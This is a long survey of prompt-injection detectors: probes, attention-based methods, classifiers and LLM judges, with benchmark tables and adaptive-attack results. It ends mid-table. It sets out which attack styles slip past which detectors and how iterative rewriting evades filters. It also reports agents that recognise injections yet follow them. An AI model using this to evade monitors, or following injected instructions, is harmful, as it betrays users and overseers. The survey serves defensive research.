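A known-answer check doesn't reveal which instruction led the model to return the key, but the model's computation may differ depending on which one it followed. If the sentence in the newsletter draws the model away from the user's request, this may be detectable in the numbers the model computes before its first word. Several detectors examine those numbers. They need no secret key, and most finish before the model writes anything.

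### Activations, attention and probes

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a change and adds it to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. The numbers at any point are the model's activations. Detectors often use the activations at the last token of the input, because the model computes the first word of its answer from that token's vector.

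Tokens influence each other through attention heads, and each layer has several. For every token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, then combines their information in those proportions. For example, a head at the last token might put a weight of 0.6 on "summarise my unread mail" and spread the rest over the emails.

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a vector of activations $h$ as its input. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

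$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate probe of this kind for each layer. Training adjusts only the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$, not the language model. A probe this simple can work only if the activations already differ consistently between clean and contaminated text.

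### Where the attention goes

An early detector of this kind measures attention. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that an injection makes certain heads at the last token shift attention from the user's instruction to the injected one. To find those heads, they compared 30 random sentences with and without a simple context-ignoring attack. They kept a head only if the attack reduced its attention to the real instruction by a wide and consistent margin. In Llama 3, this left about three of the 1,024 heads (0.3%). The detector averages these heads' attention to the user's instruction and flags the text if the average is too low.

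Attention Tracker had an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00 with five models on two collections of mostly short texts. Hung and colleagues concluded that the same attention heads work on any kind of data.

Later tests on agents contradict this. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, got an average AUC of 0.97 on one of the original collections but 0.57 on AgentDojo (0.5 is guessing). The exact AgentDojo figure is uncertain because they had only 51 samples. In one model, about 42% of the heads gave the user's request more attention when an injection was present, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all such heads. A classifier that gave each head its own positive or negative weight reached 0.94 when trained on other AgentDojo samples, but 0.62 when trained on the original random sentences.

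### Detecting the presence of an instruction

Attention Tracker needs the user's request, because it measures attention to that request. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only the email, then apply a linear probe to the last token's vector at layer 14. They reason that a model trained to follow instructions must represent internally whether a text contains one. In the base version, which lacks that training, no layer worked well.

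The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 texts. The clean half came from Wikipedia and from the data that accompanies instructions in Alpaca, a collection of example tasks. Most of the contaminated half were similar texts with an Alpaca instruction added, and the rest were instructions on their own. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer of the model and kept the one that did best on held-out texts.

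PIShield flagged an average of 0.5% of texts across six clean collections, and no more than 2% in any of them. Across eight collections of attacks, it missed 1.4% on average and 6% at worst. In the two clean collections with documents of up to 10,000 words, PIShield flagged 2% and 0%, while Attention Tracker flagged 99% and 98%. But each had only 100 documents, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Zou and colleagues inserted the injection three times in the long contaminated documents to strengthen the attack, which may also have made the injection easier to detect. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe missed 15% of injections in one of these contaminated collections.

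A check takes about 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.75 for DataSentinel in the same test, so checking all twelve emails would take less than half a second. Zou and colleagues say the method needs no additional model inference. It doesn't generate an answer, but the detection model still has to process each email alone, while the backend model processes the email together with the user's request.

PIShield responds to instructions regardless of whom they are for. This should help against DataFlip, which contains an instruction whatever answer it produces, although Zou and colleagues didn't test this. It is a drawback with harmless requests, like the one in Daniel's email to a colleague. None of the clean training texts contained an instruction, so the probe had no such requests to learn from. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions may cause false alarms.

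### Telling helpful instructions from hostile ones

*AlignSentinel* tries to solve this problem by comparing the text with the user's request. It classifies the text as containing an instruction that conflicts with the request, an instruction that fits it, or no instruction. If the user asks for help with an essay, a grammar tool's advice to use the active voice fits the request. The sentence about the link conflicts with the user's request for a summary.

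The detector uses the attention from each token of the text to each token of the request. A 500-token newsletter and a six-token request form 3,000 pairs of tokens, and each pair has one attention value per head, or 1,024 values in Llama-3.1-8B. One version averages each head's values across all the pairs and feeds the 1,024 averages to a small neural network. The other runs each pair through part of the network before averaging, which preserves more detail about individual words.

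GPT-4o wrote the training and test data, which cover eight areas such as shopping and coding, with ten imaginary agents in each. For attacks through tools, each agent had about 200 texts with instructions that conflicted with its task, 100 with instructions that fit the task, and 100 without instructions. The classifier was trained on eight agents per area and tested on the other two. With three language models, the more detailed version flagged about 1% of harmless tool results and missed 2–3% of conflicting ones.

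The third category contributed only a little to this accuracy. A version of the simpler detector with two categories, conflicting and harmless, flagged at most 4% of harmless tool results in any area, compared with 1% for the three-category version. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the attention values and the training data.

The detector also did fairly well on data that GPT-4o had not written for it. On samples from Liu and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, the more detailed version flagged 0–6% of clean texts and missed 0–5% of attacks, depending on the language model. The simpler version missed no attacks but flagged 3–15% of clean texts. That benchmark has almost no harmless instructions, so it doesn't test the method's main advantage. Daniel's email is also hard to place in the three categories. His request neither helps with the summary nor tries to replace it, and the printed examples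 of harmless instructions are all advice relevant to the user's task.

### Recognising an injection or giving in to it

A high score from one of these detectors could mean that the model's internal activity reflects the presence of a suspicious instruction, or that the instruction is already affecting the answer. Gupta and Tembey tested whether different methods detect different things in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026). They gave 2,000 attacks to each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and used another language model to judge whether each answer carried out the injected instruction. By this measure, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. They then compared the successful and failed attacks separately with the same 1,000 clean texts.

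The table shows the AUC for five methods. The exposure probe comes from Dong and colleagues. The role probe, adapted from Ye and colleagues, measures how closely the model's internal representation of the untrusted text resembles that of a developer's instructions. J-lens, an Anthropic method, translates activations into words that the model may be about to use, and a classifier then looks for words associated with attacks.

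| Method | Qwen, attack succeeded | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack succeeded | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Exposure probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| J-lens | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Attention Tracker was best at detecting successful attacks, and PIShield was best at detecting failed ones. On Qwen, both had an AUC of 0.79 across all attacks, so a single overall score would not show this difference.

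Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection produces a strong sign of its presence but is also easy for the model to refuse. A subtle one may be harder to recognise and more effective. In *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), success varied with the approach when Llama-3.1-8B summarised long email threads containing an injection meant to get a link into the summary. The combined attack, which openly tells the model to drop its instructions, worked 25% of the time, while a message that claimed to come from someone in authority worked 70%.

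An agent can also recognise an injection without resisting it. Gupta and Tembey cite results from Dong and colleagues on 634 steps at which an agent had received an injection and the exposure probe had flagged it. In 47% of those steps, the agent explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it.

The way the researchers built the test could partly explain the division between the methods. They replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, and these ended with an extra sentence telling the model to carry out the embedded instruction. These versions made up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a method could have scored well there by responding to the extra sentence. But they made up only 7% of those on Qwen, where Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was just as large.

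PIShield was also at a disadvantage. Gupta and Tembey trained it on 680 pairs of texts instead of 20,000 texts, and they gave it the user's task along with the untrusted content, so even clean prompts contained an instruction. Its low score on successful attacks reflects this adaptation, and the original might do better. The study also set no thresholds, so a developer can't tell how many attacks even a method with an AUC of 0.95 would catch at a 1% false positive rate.

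A probe can be trained to predict whether an injection will succeed, not just whether one is present. Gupta and Tembey cite *BASIS*, a 2026 paper by Qin and colleagues, in which a probe trained to detect injections had a perfect AUC at that task but only 0.71 at predicting which attacks would succeed. A probe trained on attack success reached 0.95 at predicting it.

### What else a probe can learn

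Like other trained classifiers, a probe can learn any difference between its clean and contaminated examples. Fomin's activation probes did worse on datasets left out of training. Kawasaki and Lee trained probes on one of four collections, and the AUC was between 0.87 and 0.99 on that collection but averaged only 0.58 on the others.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied a single agent that works from screenshots and warned that a high AUC on clean and attacked inputs doesn't prove that a probe detects malicious content. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found the same problem in six models running AgentDojo tasks. The usual test compares moments when an agent has just received an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversations. A classifier with no access to the model, using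 only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test.

They made the test harder by comparing each attack with the same point in a conversation with no attack. They also replaced the attacker's request with a harmless notice in the same format, or with an ordinary instruction to a person, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table shows what a probe flagged before and after they added the first two kinds of harmless example to its training data. The figures are medians across the six models at the default threshold.

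| Text | Familiar applications, before | Familiar applications, after | New applications, before | New applications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attack in plain wording | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

The new examples greatly reduced false alarms, even for instructions like Daniel's, which were not in the probe's training data. In new applications, though, the probe also missed many more of the plainly worded attacks. It still flags a third of harmless instructions, which is too many for an email filter, but Kale and Vishwanath intend it as a fast first check that passes suspicious texts to a slower one.

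A simple text classifier trained on the same data distinguished AgentDojo's attacks from the matching clean moments at least as well as the probe did, so access to the model's activity gave no advantage there. The probe's main advantage was that its threshold carried over better to new applications. With a threshold set on the training applications, the probe caught 82% of successful attacks in new ones, while the text classifier caught 38%.

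### Access and adaptive attackers

A developer who uses the backend model through a company's interface usually can't see the model's activations or attention, but the company can. Kale and Vishwanath report, citing a September 2026 system card, that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

Other developers can run a separate open model as the detector, as Zou and colleagues propose. This makes sense for a probe that detects the presence of an instruction, but less so for a method that measures whether an instruction is taking over, because an attack may divert the small open model but not the backend model, or the reverse.

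Attention-based detectors also need more memory, because they have to store attention weights that fast implementations of attention don't. In a test by Kawasaki and Lee with 2,048 tokens, storing these weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while a probe on activations needed 2.2. They point out that storing only the last token's attention weights would take less memory.

An attacker with a copy of the detection model and the probe can optimise text to lower the probe's score as well as to steer the backend model. Zou and colleagues tried this against PIShield with 100 rounds of GCG. PIShield missed at most 2% of the resulting texts, but Zou and colleagues did not report how many of those texts still worked as attacks. A similar test of *AlignSentinel*, with 50 rounds, raised its miss rate from zero to between 5% and 8%, while the attack's success rate without a detector fell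 from 41–49% to 17–20%. As with DataSentinel, these results could be due to a weak search or to a real conflict between evading the detector and steering the backend model.

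## Which detector catches what when several are tested on the same attacks?

Developers usually test a detector on attacks and clean texts they chose themselves, so its error rates are hard to compare with another detector's. Fairer tests, which run several detectors on the same texts, show that different detectors miss different attacks and that most do far worse on unfamiliar text than their developers reported.

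### The 2023 benchmark

In their 2023 benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested five detectors on the combined attack, which uses line breaks, a fake answer and an override phrase. The table shows the share of attacks that four of them missed, averaged over seven injected tasks. The fifth, GPT-4 acting as a judge, missed none, so the last column shows its false alarms instead.

| Target task | Plain perplexity | Windowed perplexity | Answer in wrong form | Known-answer check | Clean texts flagged by judge |
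|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting duplicate sentences | 77% | 40% | 16% | 0% | 21% |
| Correcting grammar | 100% | 99% | 100% | 12% | 23% |
| Detecting hate speech | 100% | 99% | 15% | 3% | 93% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 83% | 57% | 16% | 2% | 16% |
| Judging sentiment | 100% | 94% | 16% | 1% | 15% |
| Detecting spam | 100% | 99% | 17% | 5% | 83% |
| Summarising | 97% | 75% | 100% | 3% | 38% |

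The perplexity filters did badly because the contaminated text still reads well. The windowed filter probably did better on the duplicate-sentence and implication tasks because their clean texts are mostly edited news prose, which allows a low threshold. The clean texts for the grammar, hate speech and spam tasks are learners' ungrammatical sentences, tweets and text messages, respectively. A threshold high enough to pass 99% of those will also pass almost any readable injection.

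The judge raised false alarms most often on hateful posts and spam. Its prompt did not mention instructions, so it probably judged whether the content was acceptable. Liu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had made GPT-4 too cautious.

The check on answer format missed about one in six attacks on the five classification tasks. One of the seven injected tasks always matches the target task, so the attacker's desired answer has the right format, such as "not spam" from a spam filter. If the check missed all of these attacks and no others, its miss rate would be 14%.

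### Handwritten and gibberish attacks side by side

The 2023 benchmark had no optimised attacks. *PVDetector* (2026) tested attacks with and without optimisation on a chatbot that may only discuss recipes. The attacker is the chatbot's own user, who wants help with something else. The researchers took requests that the chatbot had refused, some everyday instructions and some exam questions, and added an attack to each. The table shows the share of attacks missed with Llama-3.1-8B as the backend model, first for everyday instructions and then for exam questions.

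| Detector | Clean flagged | Context-ignoring | Fake completion | Combined | Gibberish (GCG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain perplexity | 3% | 41%, 99% | 78%, 100% | 65%, 100% | 3%, 50% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 27%, 51% | 62%, 91% | 1%, 21% | 34%, 35% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | 2%, 26% | 99%, 91% | 0%, 0% | 56%, 37% |
| DataSentinel | 40% | 16%, 39% | 3%, 27% | 3%, 17% | 16%, 16% |
| Attention Tracker | 2% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 5%, 0% | 0%, 2% |

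The perplexity filter caught nearly all the gibberish in everyday instructions but only half of it in exam questions. Exam questions tend to be longer, so their ordinary text probably diluted the gibberish's effect on the average perplexity, which scoring the text in windows is meant to prevent.

Prompt Guard 2 caught every combined attack but missed nearly every fake completion. This fits its definition of an attack, since a fake completion can redirect a model without telling it to ignore its instructions. Attention Tracker did best of the five detectors on Llama, but it missed up to 27% of fake completions on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

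The paper's own detector, PVDetector, missed none of these attacks and flagged 0.9% of clean requests. It compares the model's internal activity on a new request with its activity on examples of permitted and forbidden requests to the same chatbot. This works for a recipe chatbot with a clear policy, but an assistant that summarises all incoming mail has no list of forbidden subjects to draw examples from.

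The clean requests in this test were all about recipes, while the attacks used other subjects, so a detector that responded only to the change of subject would have scored well.

### Short pieces of web pages

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on text an agent might encounter while browsing. They collected 991 attack texts from published attacks on web agents, and 2,707 clean texts of the same kinds. Two annotators checked the attack texts for explicit instructions and found none in 390 of them.

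One of the detectors was PromptArmor, which asks a general model whether a text contains a malicious instruction. *PromptArmor* (2025) tested the method on the agent benchmark AgentDojo with four OpenAI models as the judge. Liu, Wang and colleagues used one of them, GPT-4o. The table shows the share of attacks caught by each of the three detectors that caught any.

| Attack text | Number | PromptArmor | DataSentinel | Prompt Guard 2 |
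|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly invisible form fields, with an instruction | 62 | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Nearly invisible form fields, without one | 186 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Web page text from a benchmark called VPI | 114 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Forum posts and issue reports | 84 | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Emails and messages | 31 | 55% | 39% | 0% |
| Image captions, with an instruction | 94 | 40% | 10% | 13% |
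| Image captions, without one | 204 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Pop-ups | 216 | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Clean text flagged | 2,707 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

PromptArmor and DataSentinel were the best individual detectors, but PromptArmor caught only 46% of the texts that contained an explicit instruction, and DataSentinel caught 30%. Pop-ups account for much of the shortfall. The extra text around a pop-up's instruction seems to hide it from the detectors.

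Detectors that look for instructions had little to detect in the 390 texts that contained none. For example, an attacker can plant a form field that an agent fills in with the user's personal details without being told to. Liu, Wang and colleagues also rewrote the forum attacks by hand to remove explicit instructions while keeping their purpose, and PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%.

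DataSentinel's failure on forum posts is harder to explain. Those posts are meant to make an agent carry out actions on a website. The detection model has no website to act on, so perhaps the posts didn't distract it from repeating the key. But the VPI attacks also call for actions, and DataSentinel caught most of those.

The email results are the most relevant to the newsletter but also the least certain. PromptArmor caught 17 of 31 email attacks, so its true detection rate for them could be anywhere from about 38% to 71%. DataSentinel wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean emails and messages, which is nearly two a day for someone who receives 50 a day.

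The untuned known-answer check caught none of the 991 attack texts and flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. Its detection model, the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B, returned the key almost every time, even when the text contained an injection. This supports the earlier guess that Choudhary and colleagues found so many false alarms because they used the base version.

### DataSentinel in later tests

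DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed very few attacks in its designers' evaluation. The table shows how it did in later tests. Some of its designers also worked on *WAInjectBench*, *AlignSentinel* and *LongPIBench*.

| Test | Text checked | Clean text flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WAInjectBench* | Short pieces of web pages | 1% | 70% of those with an explicit instruction |
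| *AlignSentinel* | Tool results | 0–48% | 0–31% |
| *AlignSentinel* | Users' messages | 18–66% | 31–73% |
| *PVDetector* | Requests to a recipe chatbot | 37–40% | 3–39% |
| *LongPIBench* | Long documents | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| LeakBench | Requests for hidden instructions | not tested | 62% |

An instruction in a user's message is a poor sign of an attack, because users are supposed to give instructions. Averaged over the eight areas in *AlignSentinel*, DataSentinel flagged 49% of harmless messages and 51% of hostile ones, so it was no better than guessing. The false alarms on the recipe chatbot probably have the same cause. DataSentinel was built to check data, and developers shouldn't use it on messages from users.

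On tool results, which are closer to its intended use, the detector flagged 46% of harmless results in the language area and 48% in entertainment, but at most 6% in the other six areas. Half of the harmless results contained an instruction that fitted the user's task, so the detector could have reached the two high rates by flagging nearly all of those and nothing else. But the other areas had just as many of these instructions and few false alarms, so the wording of the instructions must matter too.

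On the same tool results, Prompt Guard 2 had no false alarms but missed 70–100% of attacks. Attention Tracker flagged 1–15% of harmless results and missed 1–49% of attacks. On average, it did about as well as DataSentinel. The AlignSentinel detector did far better than all of them, but its developers had trained it on similar agents. They could not retrain DataSentinel because its training code is not public.

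*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* reports that over 80% of 1,200 commercial applications could be made to reveal their hidden instructions. The researchers then built LeakBench, whose 600 attack queries come from online collections, handwritten attacks and the automated method PLeak. They attribute DataSentinel's 38.3% detection rate, mentioned earlier, to queries that do not try to replace the model's task.

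*PVDetector* also tested a careers chatbot that must not reveal its instructions. DataSentinel missed only 4% of leak requests that came with the combined attack, but 51% of those that came with an override phrase alone. An override phrase is an explicit attempt to replace the task, so such an attempt can't be all DataSentinel needs to detect an injection. Some of the misses may come from answers that repeat the detection instruction, including its key.

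DataSentinel also missed 84–90% of handwritten attacks on an agent that monitors a factory line. The attacker wanted the agent to change data it was only allowed to view. As with the forum posts, the detection model had no access to anything it could change, so it may have returned the key.

### Long documents

Most of these tests use short texts, but those in *LongPIBench* run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. One of its four tasks is the email summary mentioned earlier, in which the attacker wants a link added. The table shows results for the message that claims to come from someone in authority, which uses no override phrase. The last column is the share of contaminated threads flagged minus the share of clean threads flagged, which is zero for a detector that can't tell them apart.

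| Detector | Clean threads flagged | Contaminated threads missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 43% | 21% | 36 points |
| PIShield | 0% | 85% | 15 points |
| DataSentinel | 77% | 14% | 9 points |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 95% | 0% | 5 points |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 1% | 98% | 1 point |
| Known-answer check | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 100% | 0 points |

None of these detectors would be usable in an email assistant. The known-answer check flagged every thread, contaminated or not, because the detection model never returned the key. After processing thousands of tokens of email, the model may summarise or continue the thread instead. On short pieces of web pages, the check flagged almost nothing because the model returned the key too readily.

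PIShield missed far more here than in its developers' tests, where the long contaminated documents contained the injection three times. It did better on the other three tasks here, missing 13–45% and still flagging no clean documents. The email thread may have been harder because a message from an administrator looks much like the thread's other messages.

With 100 threads per task, small differences between detectors mean little. But chance can't explain the 95% false positive rate for Prompt Guard 2, which had almost no false alarms on short texts.

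### Current models as judges

GPT-4o is an old model, so a judge built on a newer one might do better. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on web pages in October 2026. Most of the authors work at the company Perplexity, which makes a browser agent. They collected injections from real websites that the agent had visited and rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy. Each attacked page has an otherwise identical copy without the injection, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the topic or source.

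The table shows results for HTML pages. Half of the test pages were clean, so the share of attacks missed can be calculated from the reported accuracy and false positive rate.

| Detector | Clean pages flagged | Attacked pages missed |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 2% |
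| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 2% |

Most of the stronger models missed very few attacks but flagged far too many clean pages. Even with GPT-6 Astra, someone whose agent visits 20 pages a day would get about three false alarms a day. Opus 5.5 had fewer false alarms but more misses. The models answered yes or no without a threshold, so part of this difference may reflect how cautious each model is rather than how well it tells attacks from clean pages. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for 25–30% of pages.

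BrowseSafe-Guard is a small classifier that Chen and colleagues trained on other pages from the benchmark. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models. Its training pages resemble the test pages, so its error rates will probably be higher on websites unlike those in the benchmark. Converting the same pages to Markdown, a simpler text format, raised its false positive rate from 1.4% to 7.4%.

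The conversion also reduced detection more for some kinds of attack than for others. Detection fell by about 4 percentage points for injections that tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, but by 14–16 points for those that assign the model a new role, offer it a supposed new tool or try to change its preferences. The injection's text was the same in both formats.

Detectors probably miss a larger share of injections in real browsing than in this benchmark. Chen and colleagues found most of their candidate pages with an existing classifier, and kept a page only if at least four of six votes from three language models identified an injection. Injections that such models tend to overlook therefore had little chance of entering the benchmark. About 96% of the injections in the full collection are worded explicitly.

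### Flagging an injection and following it anyway

Chen and colleagues also used fifteen of the models as agents. They gave each agent a user's task on a page containing an injection, and another model judged whether the agent followed the injection. In 74% of the cases where an agent followed it, the same model had flagged that page when asked to look for injections. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2%.

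Models flagged 74% of the injections they followed, only slightly below their average detection rate of about 79% for all attacked pages in the same format. The 79% is calculated from the reported accuracy and false alarms. The comparison is rough, because some models contributed many more cases than others, but it gives little sign that being able to recognise an injection protected a model from following it.

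"Following" also includes outcomes less serious than a completed attack. In a separate test on 1,024 tasks, Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent achieved the attacker's goal. The original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 2% of those tasks.

This result is a reason for developers to run a separate check, even if the check uses the same model that does the work. A call that asked Sonnet 5 only whether a page contained an injection would have flagged the 20% of pages where it later followed one, but also about a fifth of clean pages.

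### Blind spots by kind of text

The table below combines these results with those from the earlier tests. "M" marks entries measured in at least one test, and "I" marks entries inferred from how the detector works or from results on similar text. All rows cover attacks except the last, which covers false alarms.

| Kind of text | Perplexity filter | Trained classifier | General model as judge | Untuned known-answer check | DataSentinel | Internal activity |
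|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override phrases | Misses most (M) | Catches most (M) | Catches most (M) | Varies by task (M) | Catches most (M) | Catches most (M) |
| Plainly worded instructions | Misses most (I) | Often misses (M) | Varies by prompt and text (M) | Often misses (M) | Varies widely (M) | Varies by method and length (M) |
| Gibberish triggers | Catches most, with windows (M) | Misses many (M) | Catches them if the request is readable (I) | Varies by model (I) | Catches most (M) | Catches most (M) |
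| Fluent optimised text | Misses most (M) | Misses it if unlike the training data (I) | Varies (I) | Can miss all (M) | Varies by attack (I) | Varies (I) |
| Same-task manipulation | Misses it (I) | Misses most (M) | Misses most (I) | Misses most (I) | Misses many (M) | Misses most (I) |
| Leak requests | Misses most (I) | Catches many (M) | Catches most (I) | Often misses (I) | Often misses (M) | Catches most (M) |
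| Clean text with instructions | Few false alarms (I) | From almost none to most (M) | Often many false alarms (M) | False alarms if the model obeys (I) | Often many false alarms (M) | Few to many, by method (M) |

An "M" can be based on little evidence. For leak requests, the entries for classifiers and internal activity come from 100 queries to the careers chatbot. Attention Tracker caught all of them, while Prompt Guard 2 missed 41% of those with a fake completion.

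Four of the six entries for fluent optimised text are inferences. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* used one search that changed tokens and another that changed whole sentences. Windowed perplexity did better against the token search, which produces less readable text.

No kind of detector does well on same-task manipulation, which needs no injected instruction.

### Why rates from different papers don't form a ranking

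PromptArmor with GPT-4o flagged 0.1% of clean texts in one test, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% in another. The first test used short pieces of text, the second used whole pages, and the prompts differed, so these rates don't show that GPT-4o is the better judge. In *WAInjectBench*, for example, pages with comments or issue reports had an average of 6.7 pieces each. DataSentinel flagged 2% of those pieces, which would mean a false alarm on about 13% of clean pages if the errors were independent.

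*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that false alarms on difficult clean texts depended on where the texts came from, while no type of attack stood out as hard to detect. One classifier had an average F1 of 0.89 across subject areas, but it missed many attacks in program code and raised many false alarms on legal text, which the average alone doesn't show.

Papers also differ in whether they run a classifier at its default threshold or choose one for their data. In *PIDS-Bench*, the best threshold for ProtectAI's classifier was 0.002 instead of the usual 0.5, so the two practices could produce very different error rates for the same detector.

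Even the ranking of detectors changes from one benchmark to another, as Liu found when testing fifteen detectors on the outputs of agents' tools. A developer choosing between two detectors should run both on the same sample of the application's own text and on copies of that sample with attacks inserted. The developer should set each detector's threshold using clean texts that are not in the test.

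## How much protection is left when attackers adapt, and does combining detectors help?

An attacker who can keep revising the newsletter needs only one version that passes the detector and still steers the assistant. Detectors do much worse against attackers like this than against a fixed list of attacks.

### What adaptive tests found

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and got past all of them. Some attacks came from human testers, and others from automated attackers that revised their text based on how the defended system responded.

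Four of the twelve defences were filters that screen text, including Model Armor, a commercial product from Google. The table shows results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the backend model. The static attack comes with the benchmark. The number of attempts is the median needed for a first success, excluding cases where the attack never succeeded.

| Filter | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Attempts needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
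|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard looked perfect in the static test and still did best in the adaptive one, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a filter. That fits the many false alarms Liu found on the same benchmark. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would stay as resistant if a developer tuned it to an acceptable false positive rate.

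They also trained a language model to write attacks against DataSentinel, using the method description in the DataSentinel paper. The attacks got past the detector in every case, and the backend model did the injected task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. As with DataFlip, the detection model returned the key for contaminated text. The test covered only two tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection, so it doesn't give a general miss rate for DataSentinel.

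People did even better than the automated search in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to 500 of them could try each scenario and the search had a single run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

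*PIArena* allows a more direct comparison because it runs every defence on the same 13 datasets. In its adaptive attack, a language model rewrites an injection based on the defence's response. The injected tasks, such as adding phishing links or advertisements to an answer, resemble the newsletter example. The table shows average attack success and, in the last column, the average score on the user's task without an attack.

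| Detector | Plain injection | Combined attack | Adaptive attack | Score without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 72% | 99% | 0.74 |
| Prompt Guard | 30% | 25% | 92% | 0.66 |
| PIGuard | 27% | 22% | 79% | 0.72 |
| DataSentinel | 26% | 12% | 45% | 0.55 |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.15 |

Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack by flagging nearly everything, so the score on ordinary tasks fell sharply. DataSentinel's average combines many missed attacks on short texts with the false alarms on long ones mentioned earlier. The adaptive attack succeeded 78–84% of the time on four collections of short texts. It never succeeded on a task of finding a passage in a long document, but the score on clean documents there fell from 1.0 to 0.08.

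### Does a real attacker have this much access?

Anthropic raises an objection to such tests in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's own adaptive tests, the attacker optimises against the exact scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and every failed attempt increases the chance that somebody notices.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to learn whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power. It is acceptable for a defence to depend on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but they don't count a few days of GPU time as that kind of difficulty.

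Their results also suggest that attackers need little computing power. The median successful attack on the four filters took between 21 and 46 attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *PIArena* used a model with only 4 billion parameters to rewrite its attacks. Feedback is probably harder to get. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search received each filter's confidence score, whereas an attacker who sends a newsletter to a stranger learns almost nothing if the attack fails. But if the assistant is a public product, the attacker can open an account, test versions of the newsletter there, and send the one that works to thousands of people.

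Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed, even when a developer combines a resistant model with a detector. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The September system card gives similar figures for coding agents. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models and gave it 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic's injection probes, which screen what an agent's tools return, had a much larger effect on single attempts than on persistent attacks:

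| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | With probes | Scenarios broken at least once, no probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
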